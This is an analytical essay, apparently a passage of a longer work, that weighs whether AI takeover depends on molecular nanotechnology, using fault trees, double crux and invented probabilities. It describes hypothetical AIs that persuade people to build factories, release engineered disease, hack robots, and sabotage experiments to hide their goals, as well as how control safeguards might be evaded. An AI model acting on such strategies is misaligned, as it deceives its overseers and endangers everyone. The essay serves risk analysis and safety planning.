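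The AI in this story wins mostly through politics. It persuades people to build the robot factories and hand over control of them, and it uses its weapons only at the end. It has more than two years to prepare. Everyone can see the factories, but people think the factories are making them rich and keeping them safe, so the attack comes as a surprise.

Sable, whose engineered disease comes in waves, is in a weaker position when it attacks, because it would still need the survivors to keep the power stations running.

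Greenblatt thinks an AI might not need to attack for a long time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the most plausible story was one in which "humans give the AIs everything they need". In this story, AIs sabotage the experiments that would reveal their true goals but otherwise behave well. They cure diseases and build up industry, and people congratulate themselves that AI has turned out safe. He thinks people might stay deceived indefinitely.

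These stories counter a common argument for the importance of nanotechnology, that people would notice any conventional preparation and stop it. People may notice a robot factory without seeing any reason to close it. But the stories are not independent evidence that conventional means would work, because their writers already believed in the danger, had read many of the same arguments, and could decide how the characters would behave.

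### The objection that the conventional steps are hard too

Fods12, a critic who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers accounts of this kind superficial. He argues that the scenarios of Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Cotra all take difficult practical steps for granted. His objections concern persuasion, scientific research and the building of weapons.

Fods12 argues that Napoleon and Hitler won followers largely through personal presence, which an AI that communicates by text or video would lack. It could rely on a human front man, but would then depend on that person's loyalty. Governments could freeze its money and blockade any territory it held. Even Vladimir Putin, who controls a large state, has trouble imposing his will on other countries. Fods12 also doubts that anyone would train an AI to manipulate crowds, or that the skill would come automatically with general intelligence.

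A commenter replied that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne, and that an AI would learn social skills by reading the internet and talking to millions of people. The second point looks stronger now that chatbots do talk to millions of people. But getting someone to trust a chatbot's advice is much easier than getting an army to obey it, and an AI in Karnofsky's scenario would need something closer to an army's obedience unless it already controlled the army's machines.

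Fods12 objects that more thinking doesn't reliably speed up science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, without any clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Many fields lack good data and instruments, which an AI can't obtain just by thinking. Fods12 rejects the comparison with AlphaZero, an AI that mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, because a scientist can't discover how the world works by playing against a copy. The commenter agrees that self-play wouldn't be enough, but argues that a society of AIs would also think and share ideas much faster than a human one, and that greater intelligence could replace some experiments because a cleverer scientist chooses better ones.

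His examples of slow engineering are the F-35 fighter, which took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and an American aircraft carrier that took about ten years to build and fit out. He concludes that an AI would probably need years to design and build a nanofactory, and that doing so in secret would be even harder. He thinks a deadly germ would also need years of laboratory work and testing. The commenter compared a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who completes a video game far faster than even good players, and argued that it would need only one powerful technology for which intelligence could largely replace experiments.

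These examples count against the nanotechnology route more than against conventional ones. An AI doesn't have to spend 15 years developing a fighter if it can take control of existing ones, and robots and data centres are also already in production. The AI in *AI 2027* saves most of its development time by taking over an industry that people help it build. But this replaces an engineering problem with a political one, because the AI has to get people to hand over the machines or seize them without being stopped.

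Fods12 and the commenter may also disagree more about danger than about timing. Fods12 expects that an AI would need years to build even a nanofactory. The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanomachines to take between a day and five years, and guessed that Fods12 would say three to ten. If it takes around four years, both could be right about how long the engineering takes, and the outcome would depend on what people and AI systems did in the meantime.

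## The view that sudden, unopposed takeover depends on nanotechnology

If an AI needed years to prepare, people would have years to notice and stop it. For this reason, some people who accept that AI could defeat humanity by conventional means think it would need nanotechnology to do so suddenly and without opposition.

### The argument in six premises

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might affect the world, makes much of the argument for this view in its reply to Yudkowsky's image of everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips, which wear out after some years and come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and learn it from one another on the job. If all these people died tomorrow, the AI would probably not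 last long.

The full argument for the importance of nanotechnology has six premises:

1. An AI that seizes power to pursue long-term goals has to keep its computers running for a long time afterwards.
2. Those computers depend on human workers, so an AI that killed the workers too early would destroy itself.
3. Replacing the workers with robots and automated factories would take a long time.
4. People would notice this happening, understand the danger and put a stop to it.
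5. A small, fast, self-replicating technology could replace the workers without long or visible preparation.
6. Molecular nanotechnology is the only technology that could do this.

If all six are true, an AI needs nanotechnology to strike suddenly and survive.

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI needs its own means of manufacture before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers on. He gave this as his reason for rejecting a commenter's suggestion that he talk about pandemics instead of nanomachines. He preferred the example of algae, which a superintelligence might alter to build computers. In the same discussion, he said that a moderately intelligent AI couldn't rebuild a collapsed economy with today's robots, but that he expected a superintelligence could. His argument therefore depends on self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and machines running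 without human labour. It depends on nanotechnology only if the AI isn't intelligent enough to achieve this with ordinary machines.

An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts compares this to human murder-suicide and considers it a real but smaller problem. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

People disagree much more about whether the AI would have to replace its human workers before it attacked. Byrnes thinks a few robots could scavenge enough chips and solar panels to begin rebuilding afterwards. AI Impacts answers that an AI which had never run a chip factory would be risking its whole future on untested skills. Good robots would reduce that risk but not remove it, since most people have hands capable of a chip engineer's work but have never learned to do it. A commenter under the essay objected that AI Impacts had not tried to solve these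 problems from the AI's side, and so had missed obvious partial solutions. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many.

The AI could instead keep some of the workers alive. AI Impacts doubts this, because the AI would need the cooperation of many specialists scattered around the world. Another writer imagines an AI that releases a disease and controls the only medicine that holds it off, to force a small, hand-picked group to maintain its hardware while everyone else dies. A small group could perhaps keep existing computers running for years, but it could hardly staff today's chip industry. The AI would still have to find a simpler way of making chips before the old ones failed.

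The premises about nanotechnology are the least tested. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, expects that a vast population of superhuman AIs will probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of appearing. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, divides this prediction into two claims in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Epoch considers it quite plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but says almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be for such AIs to develop particular technologies. It wants researchers to choose a technology, specify how many AIs are working on it and what equipment they have, and estimate how long the work would take.

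Epoch could think of only one public example of such work, a design by Damon Binder for a solar power system that might double in size within weeks. If Binder is right, nanotechnology isn't the only technology that could grow quickly. But he assumes an economy with plenty of robot labour, which an AI that attacked today wouldn't have.

### Logistics

The commenter who argued with Byrnes about rebuilding sees two main disagreements about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to overwhelming power. One is about how much smarter AI can get without more computing power, and the other is about logistics. An army normally depends on long supply lines, but an AI with Drexler's machines could make what it needed from whatever was nearby, which the commenter calls a modern version of living off the land.

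Without such machines, the AI has to obtain more chips and robots before it can fight. The commenter thinks a significant part of the probability of doom depends on superintelligence making getting them trivial. The commenter is willing to assume that the necessary technology is possible, but expects it to take at least a year of real-world experiments. During that time, people could try to make deals with AI systems and use AI control, which means safeguards meant to work even if the AI is misaligned.

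How good the safeguards have to be depends on what happens to an AI that fails. The commenter mentions a set of defences that worked 93 per cent of the time. An AI free to keep trying would have about a 52 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts. If people shut it down after its first failure, its chance would stay at 7 per cent. An AI that could build a nanofactory soon after escaping might need to get through only once, but one that had to gather robots and chips would need to avoid discovery for months, and the company that made it would have many chances to catch it.

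faul_sname, who called nanotechnology "load bearing", makes a related point in another LessWrong discussion. Somebody had suggested that a superintelligence might build its own infrastructure surprisingly quickly by means nobody had thought of. faul_sname replied that this was exactly the claim for which people wanted evidence. An AI's ability to think of new methods doesn't show that any of them would avoid supply chains and slow experiments.

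### Whether people would detect the project

titotal doubts that an AI could build nanomachines unnoticed. At the end of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal argues that people would have "a very good chance of detecting and stopping" such a project, as long as they bothered to look.

The AI would need people or machines to do its laboratory work. Human technicians would work at human speed, so titotal doesn't expect them to finish within a few years. An automated laboratory might be quicker, but people would have to build it first, which titotal thinks would probably also take more than a few years. A critic of Yudkowsky on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, adds that the AI couldn't easily disguise its experiments as something harmless, because most of what it needed to learn would be specific to nanomachines and couldn't be learned from unrelated experiments.

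Conventional preparations would also be visible. AI Impacts points out that it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid than whether it is lying about its goals.

If titotal is right, an AI would have to spend years building the first nanofactory, and the work would be conspicuous, so nanotechnology wouldn't allow a sudden strike either. Together with the load-bearing argument, which holds that a sudden takeover depends on nanotechnology, this counts against a sudden takeover. Whether nanomachines would need such long experiments is a separate dispute about chemistry and simulation.

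Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, questioned titotal's assumption that the AIs would work in secret. He imagined a million superintelligences working with "an obedient human nation of servants", and thought they might build a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year or two. The humans could do the physical work without understanding it, so they needn't slow the AIs to a human pace. He agreed that working in secret would probably be much harder. titotal replied that some of the servants would surely tell outsiders about the plan, unless the AIs could control people's minds, in which case they would hardly need nanotechnology.

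This is a good reply if the question is how AI would take over. An AI that commands an obedient nation has already completed much of the takeover by political means. Another contribution to the discussion made the more general point that if AI can invent nanotechnology only after defeating humanity, it can't use nanotechnology to win. Nanotechnology might still determine whether the AI kept people alive afterwards as workers.

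### What each conclusion needs

People who disagree about nanotechnology often have different conclusions in mind. faul_sname complains that they use "AI x-risk" for both Yudkowsky's sudden takeover and a gradual loss of human control, which are very different and require measures that hardly overlap. The table separates six conclusions. A "fast route" here means any way for an AI to win within months.

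| Conclusion | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is possible eventually | Neither nanotechnology nor another fast route | AI systems could gain control over many years through politics and ordinary automation, while people built the factories for them. |
| It happens within months | Nanotechnology or another fast route | Seizing robots and weapons that people had already built could be as quick as building nanomachines. |
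| It comes without warning | In a world like today's, nanotechnology or something equally small and fast; in a highly automated world, neither | Mines, robots and chip factories are hard to hide, but an AI doesn't have to build them if people already have. |
| One AI acts alone | Nanotechnology or another fast route | An AI that grows slowly gives its rivals time to catch up and join forces against it. |
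| Everyone dies | Neither | A self-sufficient AI could kill people with disease and drones. Only everyone dying at the same moment calls for something like nanomachines. |
| Humanity gets only one attempt at alignment | Neither, although a fast route makes an early mistake more likely to be final | A takeover is permanent however it happens, but a slow one leaves time to catch earlier failures. |

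Nanotechnology would help an AI most if it attacked in a world like today's, and less as automation spreads. One LessWrong commenter imagines a future in which people rely on robots at home and in industry, and a stealthy AI hacks many of them and uses them to attack everyone at once. That attack could be just as sudden as the one Yudkowsky describes, because people would already have spent years building the robots it needed.

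The speed of industrial growth matters to an AI acting alone because it determines how large an advantage a head start gives. Suppose two AIs are equally good at expanding their industry, but one starts a month earlier. If industry doubles every week, the leader's industry will stay about 20 times as large as its rival's. If it doubles every five weeks, the earlier estimate for robotic factories, the leader's will be less than twice as large. A rival that is only slightly behind might be able to defend people, if it wanted to.

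The claim that people get only one attempt is harder to assess. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn from weaker systems but can't correct a mistake that kills everyone. Two of his examples of dangerous AI don't start with nanotechnology. One AI hacks computers to build something smarter than itself, and the other manipulates people. But neither is self-sufficient at that stage. If people discovered either one then and managed to shut it down, they could learn from the failure and try again.

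The critic on the Alignment Forum goes further, arguing that as long as an AI can't replace people, it may have reason to do useful and harmless work even if its ultimate goals are misaligned, so researchers could study it and improve the next version. But an AI that behaves well because it needs people gives little evidence of how it will behave once it no longer needs them. *AGI Ruin* similarly warns that some problems may appear only in very capable systems. Without nanotechnology, people would probably get more practice at aligning AI, but they would eventually have to trust an AI that could manage without them, and that attempt would still have to succeed.

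### Pivotal acts

Nanotechnology also appears in plans to prevent a takeover. Yudkowsky wants the first group with a safe AI to perform a "pivotal act", which means stopping everybody else from building an unsafe one. He expects that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that an agreement among the most powerful groups would only delay the problem, because chips are everywhere and the necessary knowledge keeps spreading. In his view, a weak AI might be safe but couldn't stop the other groups.

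His usual example of a pivotal act is using nanomachines to destroy the world's graphics processors. He calls this a mild overestimate of the power required, and thinks it would be needlessly difficult to do safely because the machines would have to find chips all over a complicated world. But he believes that any AI strong enough for a pivotal act would be dangerous if misaligned, and that nobody has found a weaker act that would work.

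The critic on the Alignment Forum objects that starting with nanobots means taking one of the most dangerous steps first. The AI would need laboratories and extensive help with physical experiments. If its operators believed that only a pivotal act could save the world, they might do whatever it asked. They would then be giving an imperfectly aligned AI the physical abilities it had lacked. The critic would rather keep the AI dependent on people while researchers work on its alignment, and thinks that even pivotal acts that don't give an AI such abilities are probably a bad idea.

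Other commenters doubt that the group would get that far. One expects the nearest government to arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as the act occurs. Another argues that intelligence can't much shorten the time it takes to build new factories and supply chains, so the group would reveal what it had long before it was ready. Hacking might avoid the need to build them, but it would have to disable every rival project, including any backups kept off the network.

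These are the same objections that people raise against a sudden takeover. If nanomachines take years to develop and are hard to hide, a well-meaning group can't use them for a quick rescue, just as a misaligned AI can't use them for a surprise attack. This would rule out the best-known way to carry out a pivotal act, and it would also make such an act less urgent. Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act because he expects some other company's AI to destroy the world within months or a few years, and that becomes less likely if the fastest means of destruction isn't available.

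### Whether a warning would help

Even if people had plenty of warning, they might not act on it. In *AI 2027*, everybody can see the robot factories, and governments encourage them. The premise that people would notice and stop an AI's preparations assumes that they would see what was happening, recognise it as dangerous, and be able and willing to intervene. Most of the argument about detection is only about whether they would see it.

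People may see a hostile project and still fail to stop it. If they had a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering the project and shutting it down, they would have about a 71 per cent chance of stopping it within two years. But if they had come to depend on the project, or thought it belonged to a friendly AI, the chance could be close to zero even if they were certain to see it.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion about different kinds of takeover disagreed about what governments would do with the extra time a slow takeover would give them. One said that people could see a slow takeover happening and change the rules in response, whereas a sudden one would require laws against something that had never happened and sounded like science fiction. Others replied that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could prevent new rules even if it took over slowly. In a separate debate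 about pivotal acts, someone who doubted that governments would regulate AI in time challenged the optimists to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives germs new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The writer thought that this should be far simpler than controlling AI.

That comparison is a reason for pessimism about new laws, but a government can sometimes close a laboratory or cut off a data centre's electricity without passing one. This would be easiest before much of the economy depended on the AI. A long preparation therefore protects people only if they decide early enough which activities will prompt them to intervene, and if someone still has the power to do so.

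## How to test whether a takeover route is a crux

Nanotechnology may matter a great deal to one conclusion about AI and hardly at all to another, so a test has to begin by choosing the conclusion. The rest is mostly bookkeeping, and anyone can do it on paper:

1. Write down the exact conclusion, including the assumptions behind it.
2. List the routes that could lead to it.
3. Estimate the chance that each route would work.
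4. Cross out one route and estimate the conclusion again.
5. Check whether you added any route to the list only after crossing out another.
6. Ask what you would do differently if the route you crossed out really were impossible.

The questions about people's reasons come from double crux, a technique for making disagreements more productive. The arithmetic comes from fault trees, which engineers use to work out how a machine might fail.

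### Double crux

*Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) introduced LessWrong's readers to a technique from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches people to reason better. Two people who disagree look for another statement they also disagree about, chosen so that each would change their mind about the original question if they turned out to be wrong about this one. In Sabien's example, two people disagree about school uniforms. One supports uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is nonsense. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about this, they can stop arguing about uniforms and look for evidence about how pupils treat each other.

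Two people can make progress without settling their argument. In *Double Crux*, the version he wrote for CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts it as a success if both people accept the same if-then statements. For example, people who disagree about whether AI could take over without warning might both accept that it could if developing nanofactories takes few experiments, and couldn't if it takes many. They could then ask chemists how many experiments it would take. If they disagree about whether AI could ever take over, their double crux is less likely to be a question about chemistry.

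CFAR recommends making the disagreement concrete before looking for cruxes. For example, it is easier to decide whether Steve should have said hello when he got out of the lift yesterday than whether he should be more sociable. "AI is dangerous" is similarly vague. Two people can instead estimate how likely it is that a misaligned superintelligence would succeed within six months if it tried to take over a world like today's. This wording also makes clear that they are assuming the AI exists and wants to take over.

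Numbers help here because people use the same words for very different probabilities. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that they had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

A critic on LessWrong objected that real cruxes are rare, because thoughtful people usually believe something for many reasons, and losing any one of them only makes them somewhat less sure. Someone from CFAR replied that being a crux is a matter of degree. Going from 90 to 60 per cent confidence is still a change of mind, though a smaller one than going from 90 to 10 per cent.

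Belief in AI takeover often has several supports, so asking how far a person's probability would move if one of them were removed is more useful than asking for a yes or no. The critic also suggested a consistency check. If a belief needs several others to be true, a person shouldn't be more confident in it than in the least certain of them. Someone who gives takeover a 79 per cent chance and nanotechnology a 30 per cent chance therefore can't consistently think that takeover needs nanotechnology, though they could think that a takeover without warning needs it if they gave that a 25 per cent chance.

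Sceptics can test themselves in the same way. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on cruxes also covers the "true rejection", a person's real reason for rejecting a view. People often raise objections that are not their true rejection, and would still reject the view if those objections were fully answered. A sceptic who says that nanofactories are impossible could imagine that a company demonstrates one tomorrow. If the sceptic still wouldn't worry about takeover, perhaps because they agree with Thorstad that AI systems needn't seek power that strongly, then the impossibility of nanofactories isn't their true rejection.

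Sabien cautions that double crux had not yet been formally studied. One reader of the handbook version had also seen it go wrong when several people used it to discuss something like whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any surgery, but they searched their own beliefs for a crux instead of opening a textbook. Two people can use double crux to find which question about nanomachines matters to them, but they still need chemistry to answer it.

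### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted outcome at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. An OR gate joins events when any one of them would be enough to cause the outcome, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen. A lamp might go out because the bulb fails OR the power goes off. If the house has a generator, the power goes off only when the grid AND the generator fail.

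Such methods grew out of American missile and space programmes in the early 1960s, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Early in the Apollo project, somebody calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back safely. The result was so low that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Apollo landed six crews on the Moon and brought them all back, so the estimate was probably much too low, even though engineers knew far more about rockets than anybody knows about superintelligence.

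Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to AI. In their model, an AI that can improve itself becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

- Superintelligence is possible by this means.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
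- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Nanotechnology does not appear in any of the six conditions. Takeover routes belong further down the tree, among the ways an AI could gain its advantage. As with Carlsmith's premises, the probabilities multiply, so a route adds little to the total risk if the other conditions are unlikely.

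Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities to the conditions because many were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Readers who want to know how much a route matters have to supply their own estimates, and the results are better treated as a check on their reasoning than as a forecast.

If each route would be enough by itself, an OR gate joins them. If the routes are also independent, so that the success or failure of one is no guide to the others, the chance that at least one works is

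P = 1 − Π(1 − p)

where p is the chance that a particular route works and Π means "multiply together for all the routes". The formula finds the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from 1.

*Importance of Basic Events*, by Haugen and Rausand, defines several ways to measure how much one event matters. Birnbaum's measure, which Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the probability of the outcome if the event is certain to happen minus its probability if the event can't happen. The "improvement potential" is how far the outcome's probability would fall if the event became impossible. It equals Birnbaum's measure multiplied by the probability of the event. People who ask what would be left of their worry without nanotechnology are asking about its improvement potential.

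### An invented example

Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence tries to take over, and that it has a 0.3 chance of succeeding through nanotechnology, 0.4 through biotechnology and 0.5 through machine industry. All the numbers in this example are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance of takeover is 0.79. Without nanotechnology, it falls to 0.7.

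Now suppose the conclusion is that the AI takes over without warning. Nanotechnology still has a 0.3 chance of working unnoticed, but biotechnology has only a 0.05 chance and industry only 0.02. The chance that at least one route works is then 35 per cent, which falls to 7 per cent without nanotechnology.

| | Takeover at all | Takeover without warning |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 79% | 35% |
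| Without nanotechnology | 70% | 7% |
| Without biotechnology | 65% | 31% |
| Without industry | 58% | 34% |
| Birnbaum's measure for nanotechnology | 30 points | 93 points |
| Share of successful takeovers that needed nanotechnology | 11% | 80% |

The same person would consider nanotechnology the least important of the three routes to takeover but by far the most important route to takeover without warning, even though their opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

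The last row shows how a memorable example can mislead. Nanotechnology would work in 38 per cent of the successful takeovers in the first column (0.3 divided by 0.79). But another route would also have worked in most of those cases, so only 11 per cent of takeovers would have failed without nanotechnology. Realistic nanotechnology scenarios, however many there are, therefore don't show that takeover depends on nanotechnology.

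Haugen and Rausand point out that Birnbaum's measure does not depend on how probable the event itself is, which some may regard as a weakness. It is still a good guide to which estimates deserve more work. They suggest starting with rough numbers, calculating the measure for each event, and then spending most time finding good data on the events that score highest. In the example, raising the estimate for nanotechnology from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the chance of takeover from 79 to 85 per cent, but the chance of takeover without warning from 35 to 53 per cent. Expert advice on the chemistry is therefore more useful to someone worried about takeover without warning than to someone worried about takeover in general.

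How the tree combines the routes can matter more than any of the estimates. The example assumes that each route is enough on its own, but Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI both to defeat people and to keep running without them. Suppose that biotechnology can only defeat people, industry can only keep the AI running, and nanotechnology can do both. A takeover then needs either nanotechnology, or biotechnology and industry together. With the same three numbers, the chance of takeover is 44 per cent, and it falls to 20 per cent without nanotechnology. Two people could therefore agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether nanotechnology is a crux, because one thinks disease would be enough for a takeover and the other thinks the AI would still need people to run its power stations.

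Adding routes late can also distort the result. Someone might at first consider only nanotechnology and biotechnology, which together give 58 per cent. A critic persuades them to drop nanotechnology, leaving 40 per cent. They then remember industry and add it, which brings the total to 70 per cent, so they end up more worried than before the criticism. This could be reasonable, because if industry has a 0.5 chance of working, they should have started at 79 per cent. But it could also mean that they decided on the conclusion first and are looking for support. Writing the whole list before evaluating any of it makes it easier to tell the difference. If you think of a new route later, you can recalculate your original total with that route included and compare it with your current total.

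Biotechnology is especially hard to assess because people who know the most dangerous possibilities may refuse to describe them. In the 2023 thread about nanobots, one commenter wrote that explaining which engineered bacteria would be dangerous was a serious "infohazard", meaning information that could itself do harm. Another joked that they knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria, but that it was also an infohazard. A third worried that secrecy would keep sceptics out of the discussion and leave it to people who were inclined to believe. They suggested letting a sceptic with relevant expertise, trusted by both sides, examine the arguments in private. Without a review like that, an outsider's estimate for biotechnology depends partly on how much they trust people who won't explain their reasoning.

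### Crossing out a route and learning that it fails

Whatever makes one takeover route work might also help with the others, though we have treated them as independent so far. Someone who taught double crux at CFAR's workshops pointed out that a person's separate reasons often depend on one unstated assumption. For example, you might have many good reasons for thinking that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but none of them would matter if you discovered you were on the Moon.

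For takeover routes, that background assumption might be that the AI is exceptionally good at designing physical things. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. If so, nanotechnology has a 0.6 chance of working, biotechnology 0.7 and industry 0.8. If not, the chances are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. These average to the same 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 as before. But an exceptional AI has about a 98 per cent chance of taking over and an ordinary one only 28 per cent, so the total is 63 per cent instead of 79 per cent. The total is lower because the routes now tend to succeed or fail together, and extra successes add nothing when one route is enough.

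Removing nanotechnology only lowers the total chance of takeover from 63 to 61 per cent. An exceptional AI still has a 94 per cent chance with the other two routes, and an ordinary AI couldn't have used nanotechnology anyway.

Learning that the AI can't build nanomachines is different, because it is also evidence about the AI's general ability. Imagine 100 possible AIs, 50 exceptional and 50 ordinary. Thirty of the exceptional ones could build nanomachines, and none of the ordinary ones could. Learning that the AI you face can't rules out those 30, leaving 20 exceptional AIs and 50 ordinary ones. The chance that yours is exceptional falls from 50 to 29 per cent. It is therefore less likely to be able to take over through biotechnology or industry, and the chance of takeover falls to 47 per cent.

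It matters why the AI can't build such machines. If the laws of physics forbid them, even an exceptional AI would fail, so its failure is no evidence of how capable it is. All 100 possible AIs remain, half of them exceptional, and the chance of takeover stays at 61 per cent.

Much of the evidence about nanomachines lies between these cases. If strong bonds make molecular tools stick to whatever they carry, that is a chemistry problem with no bearing on whether an AI could run a robot factory. But if the difficulty is that no amount of thinking can replace slow experiments, it probably applies to biotechnology and industry as well. People would then have to lower their estimates for those routes too, even if their opinion of the AI's intelligence hadn't changed.

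### The exploding boilers

Commenters on titotal's post disagreed about whether refuting the nanotechnology example should make anyone less worried about AI. One said an AI wouldn't need diamondoid machines, because highly engineered bacteria could kill everything. Another thought people should notice when the proposed mechanism changed like this, and gave an analogy. Alice says a ship will sink because its boilers are going to explode, and repeats this ten times. Bob, an expert on steel and thermodynamics, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice replies that the ship will still sink, because it is going to hit a sandbar. The commenter wrote that Alice could be right, but her listeners should now believe her somewhat less, particularly if she founded a group that warns people about the ship.

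A defender of the AI argument answered that the original theory was sabotage. People kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, and a boiler explosion was one possible answer, but it was never the reason for expecting the ship to sink. The first commenter replied that if somebody says a lone saboteur will sink the ship, and always gives a boiler explosion as the method, then learning that a lone saboteur couldn't blow up the boilers is some evidence that the saboteur is less dangerous.

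The argument continued with a parody of *AGI Ruin* in which the saboteur is MacGyver, the television hero who escapes trouble by improvising with whatever is at hand. Its writer agreed that Bob's objections made a boiler explosion less likely, but said they made no measurable difference to the chance that MacGyver would sink the ship, because the boilers were only an example. If the writer had put that chance at 56.4 per cent before reading Bob, it would still be 56.4 per cent afterwards. The writer also gave a chess example, in which someone predicts that MacGyver can win from a certain position but loses when trying to demonstrate how. The loss shows very little about MacGyver, because he is the better player.

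The sceptical commenter had two replies. First, if MacGyver's believers chose ten plausible ways for him to sink the ship and all ten turned out to be impossible, that should surely reduce confidence in him, since these were meant to be the clearest examples. One failure should presumably reduce it by a smaller amount. Second, if the believers had refused to give any examples and simply insisted on MacGyver's superior skill, most people would find them less convincing, and if giving examples makes the claim more believable, losing one should make it less so.

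The sceptic is right, by probability theory, that the estimate should change. In the first version of the example, the 79 per cent is a weighted average of two possibilities. There is a 30 per cent chance that nanotechnology works, which makes takeover certain, and a 70 per cent chance that it doesn't, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of takeover. Anyone who would be more worried on learning that nanotechnology works must therefore be less worried on learning that it doesn't. Their estimate can stay the same only if learning that it works would also make no difference.

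But the change can be as small as the defender thought. If MacGyver had ten independent methods, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, his total chance would be about 99.9 per cent. Removing one would reduce it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which the defender had suggested was roughly the smallest change anyone could measure. Bob may also have shown only that the boilers are harder to blow up than Alice thought. If his arguments reduce the chance that the nanotechnology route works from 30 to 10 per cent, instead of to zero, the chance of takeover falls from 79 to 73 per cent.

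The size of the change also depends on what Bob has discovered. titotal's evidence was mostly about chemistry and what human researchers had managed, with little about how clever a superintelligence would be. In the version of the example with exceptional and ordinary AIs, that evidence is closer to the physics case, where the chance of takeover falls by two percentage points, than to the case where the AI tries and fails. The chess comparison is fair to that extent, but it wouldn't justify ignoring an AI's own failures. If an AI proved unable to manage either nanotechnology or biotechnology, the chance of takeover in that version would fall to 27 per cent, whereas crossing both routes off the list would leave it at 50 per cent. That difference supports the sceptic's point about ten failed examples, provided they fail because of a shared weakness in the AI.

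The sceptic's remark about Alice's role raises the separate question of how far people should trust her. If your main reason for believing the ship would sink was that Alice said so, and she seemed sure about the boilers, her mistake about them is a reason to doubt her about sandbars too. It matters much less if you have studied the ship yourself. Many people have taken their views about superintelligence from Yudkowsky. If one of his favourite examples failed, that would matter more for them than for a reader who reached the same conclusion independently.

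Even a listener who still expects the ship to sink has learned something from Bob, because hitting a sandbar would probably leave more time to launch the lifeboats than a boiler explosion would.

### What you would do differently

CFAR advises people to argue about actions where they can, because it is easier to settle whether to do one thing before another than which is better in general. For takeover routes, this means asking which safety measures would become more or less important if nanotechnology were impossible. If none would, nanotechnology isn't a crux for any of your decisions, however much it affects your probability estimates.

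Barrett and Baum's model includes "decision nodes", which represent choices people can make, and links them to the events they influence. Their examples include boards that review risky AI research, restrictions that confine an AI, and using some AIs to stop others from gaining too much power. None of these is specific to a particular weapon.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates measures that apply broadly from measures designed for one scenario. Describing a risk by its general features, such as whether a human or an AI causes the harm, helps identify the broad measures. Tracing the steps from an AI's abilities to the harm helps find where people could interrupt a particular scenario. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, which fits the finding that nanotechnology matters much more to one than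 to the other.

One possible measure is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request. A second is laboratory monitoring, which means watching for dangerous experiments, including those an AI arranges through people. A third is limiting AI development, which would prevent companies from building the most capable systems or delay them.

Suppose, again using invented effects, that screening halves the chance that biotechnology works, monitoring halves the chance that each of biotechnology and nanotechnology works, and limits on development halve the chance that the AI is exceptional at physical design. The table shows how many percentage points each measure would take off the chance of takeover in the version of the example where the AI may be exceptional or ordinary.

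| Measure | Nanotechnology may work | Physics forbids it | The AI proves unable to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | 3.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Laboratory monitoring | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Limits on AI development | 17.4 | 16.5 | 9.4 |

Screening DNA orders becomes more valuable if nanotechnology is impossible, because an AI that can't order a dangerous virus then has one fewer possible way to take over. Someone who dismisses nanomachines but still expects AI to be dangerous should therefore care more about screening.

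Monitoring no longer helps by guarding against nanotechnology, but it gains value in the same way as screening, so its overall value barely changes. Limits on development keep nearly all their value if physics forbids nanomachines, because they reduce the danger from all the remaining routes. They lose almost half their value if the AI proves unable to make nanomachines, because the AI is then less likely to be exceptional.

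In practice, the routes overlap. The nanotechnology story in *AGI Ruin* also starts with a DNA order, so screening might interrupt that route too. But checking orders against a list of known dangerous germs probably wouldn't flag the first part of a nanofactory, because it would be new. Checking the customer's identity and purpose might work better, unless the AI had an unwitting helper place the order.

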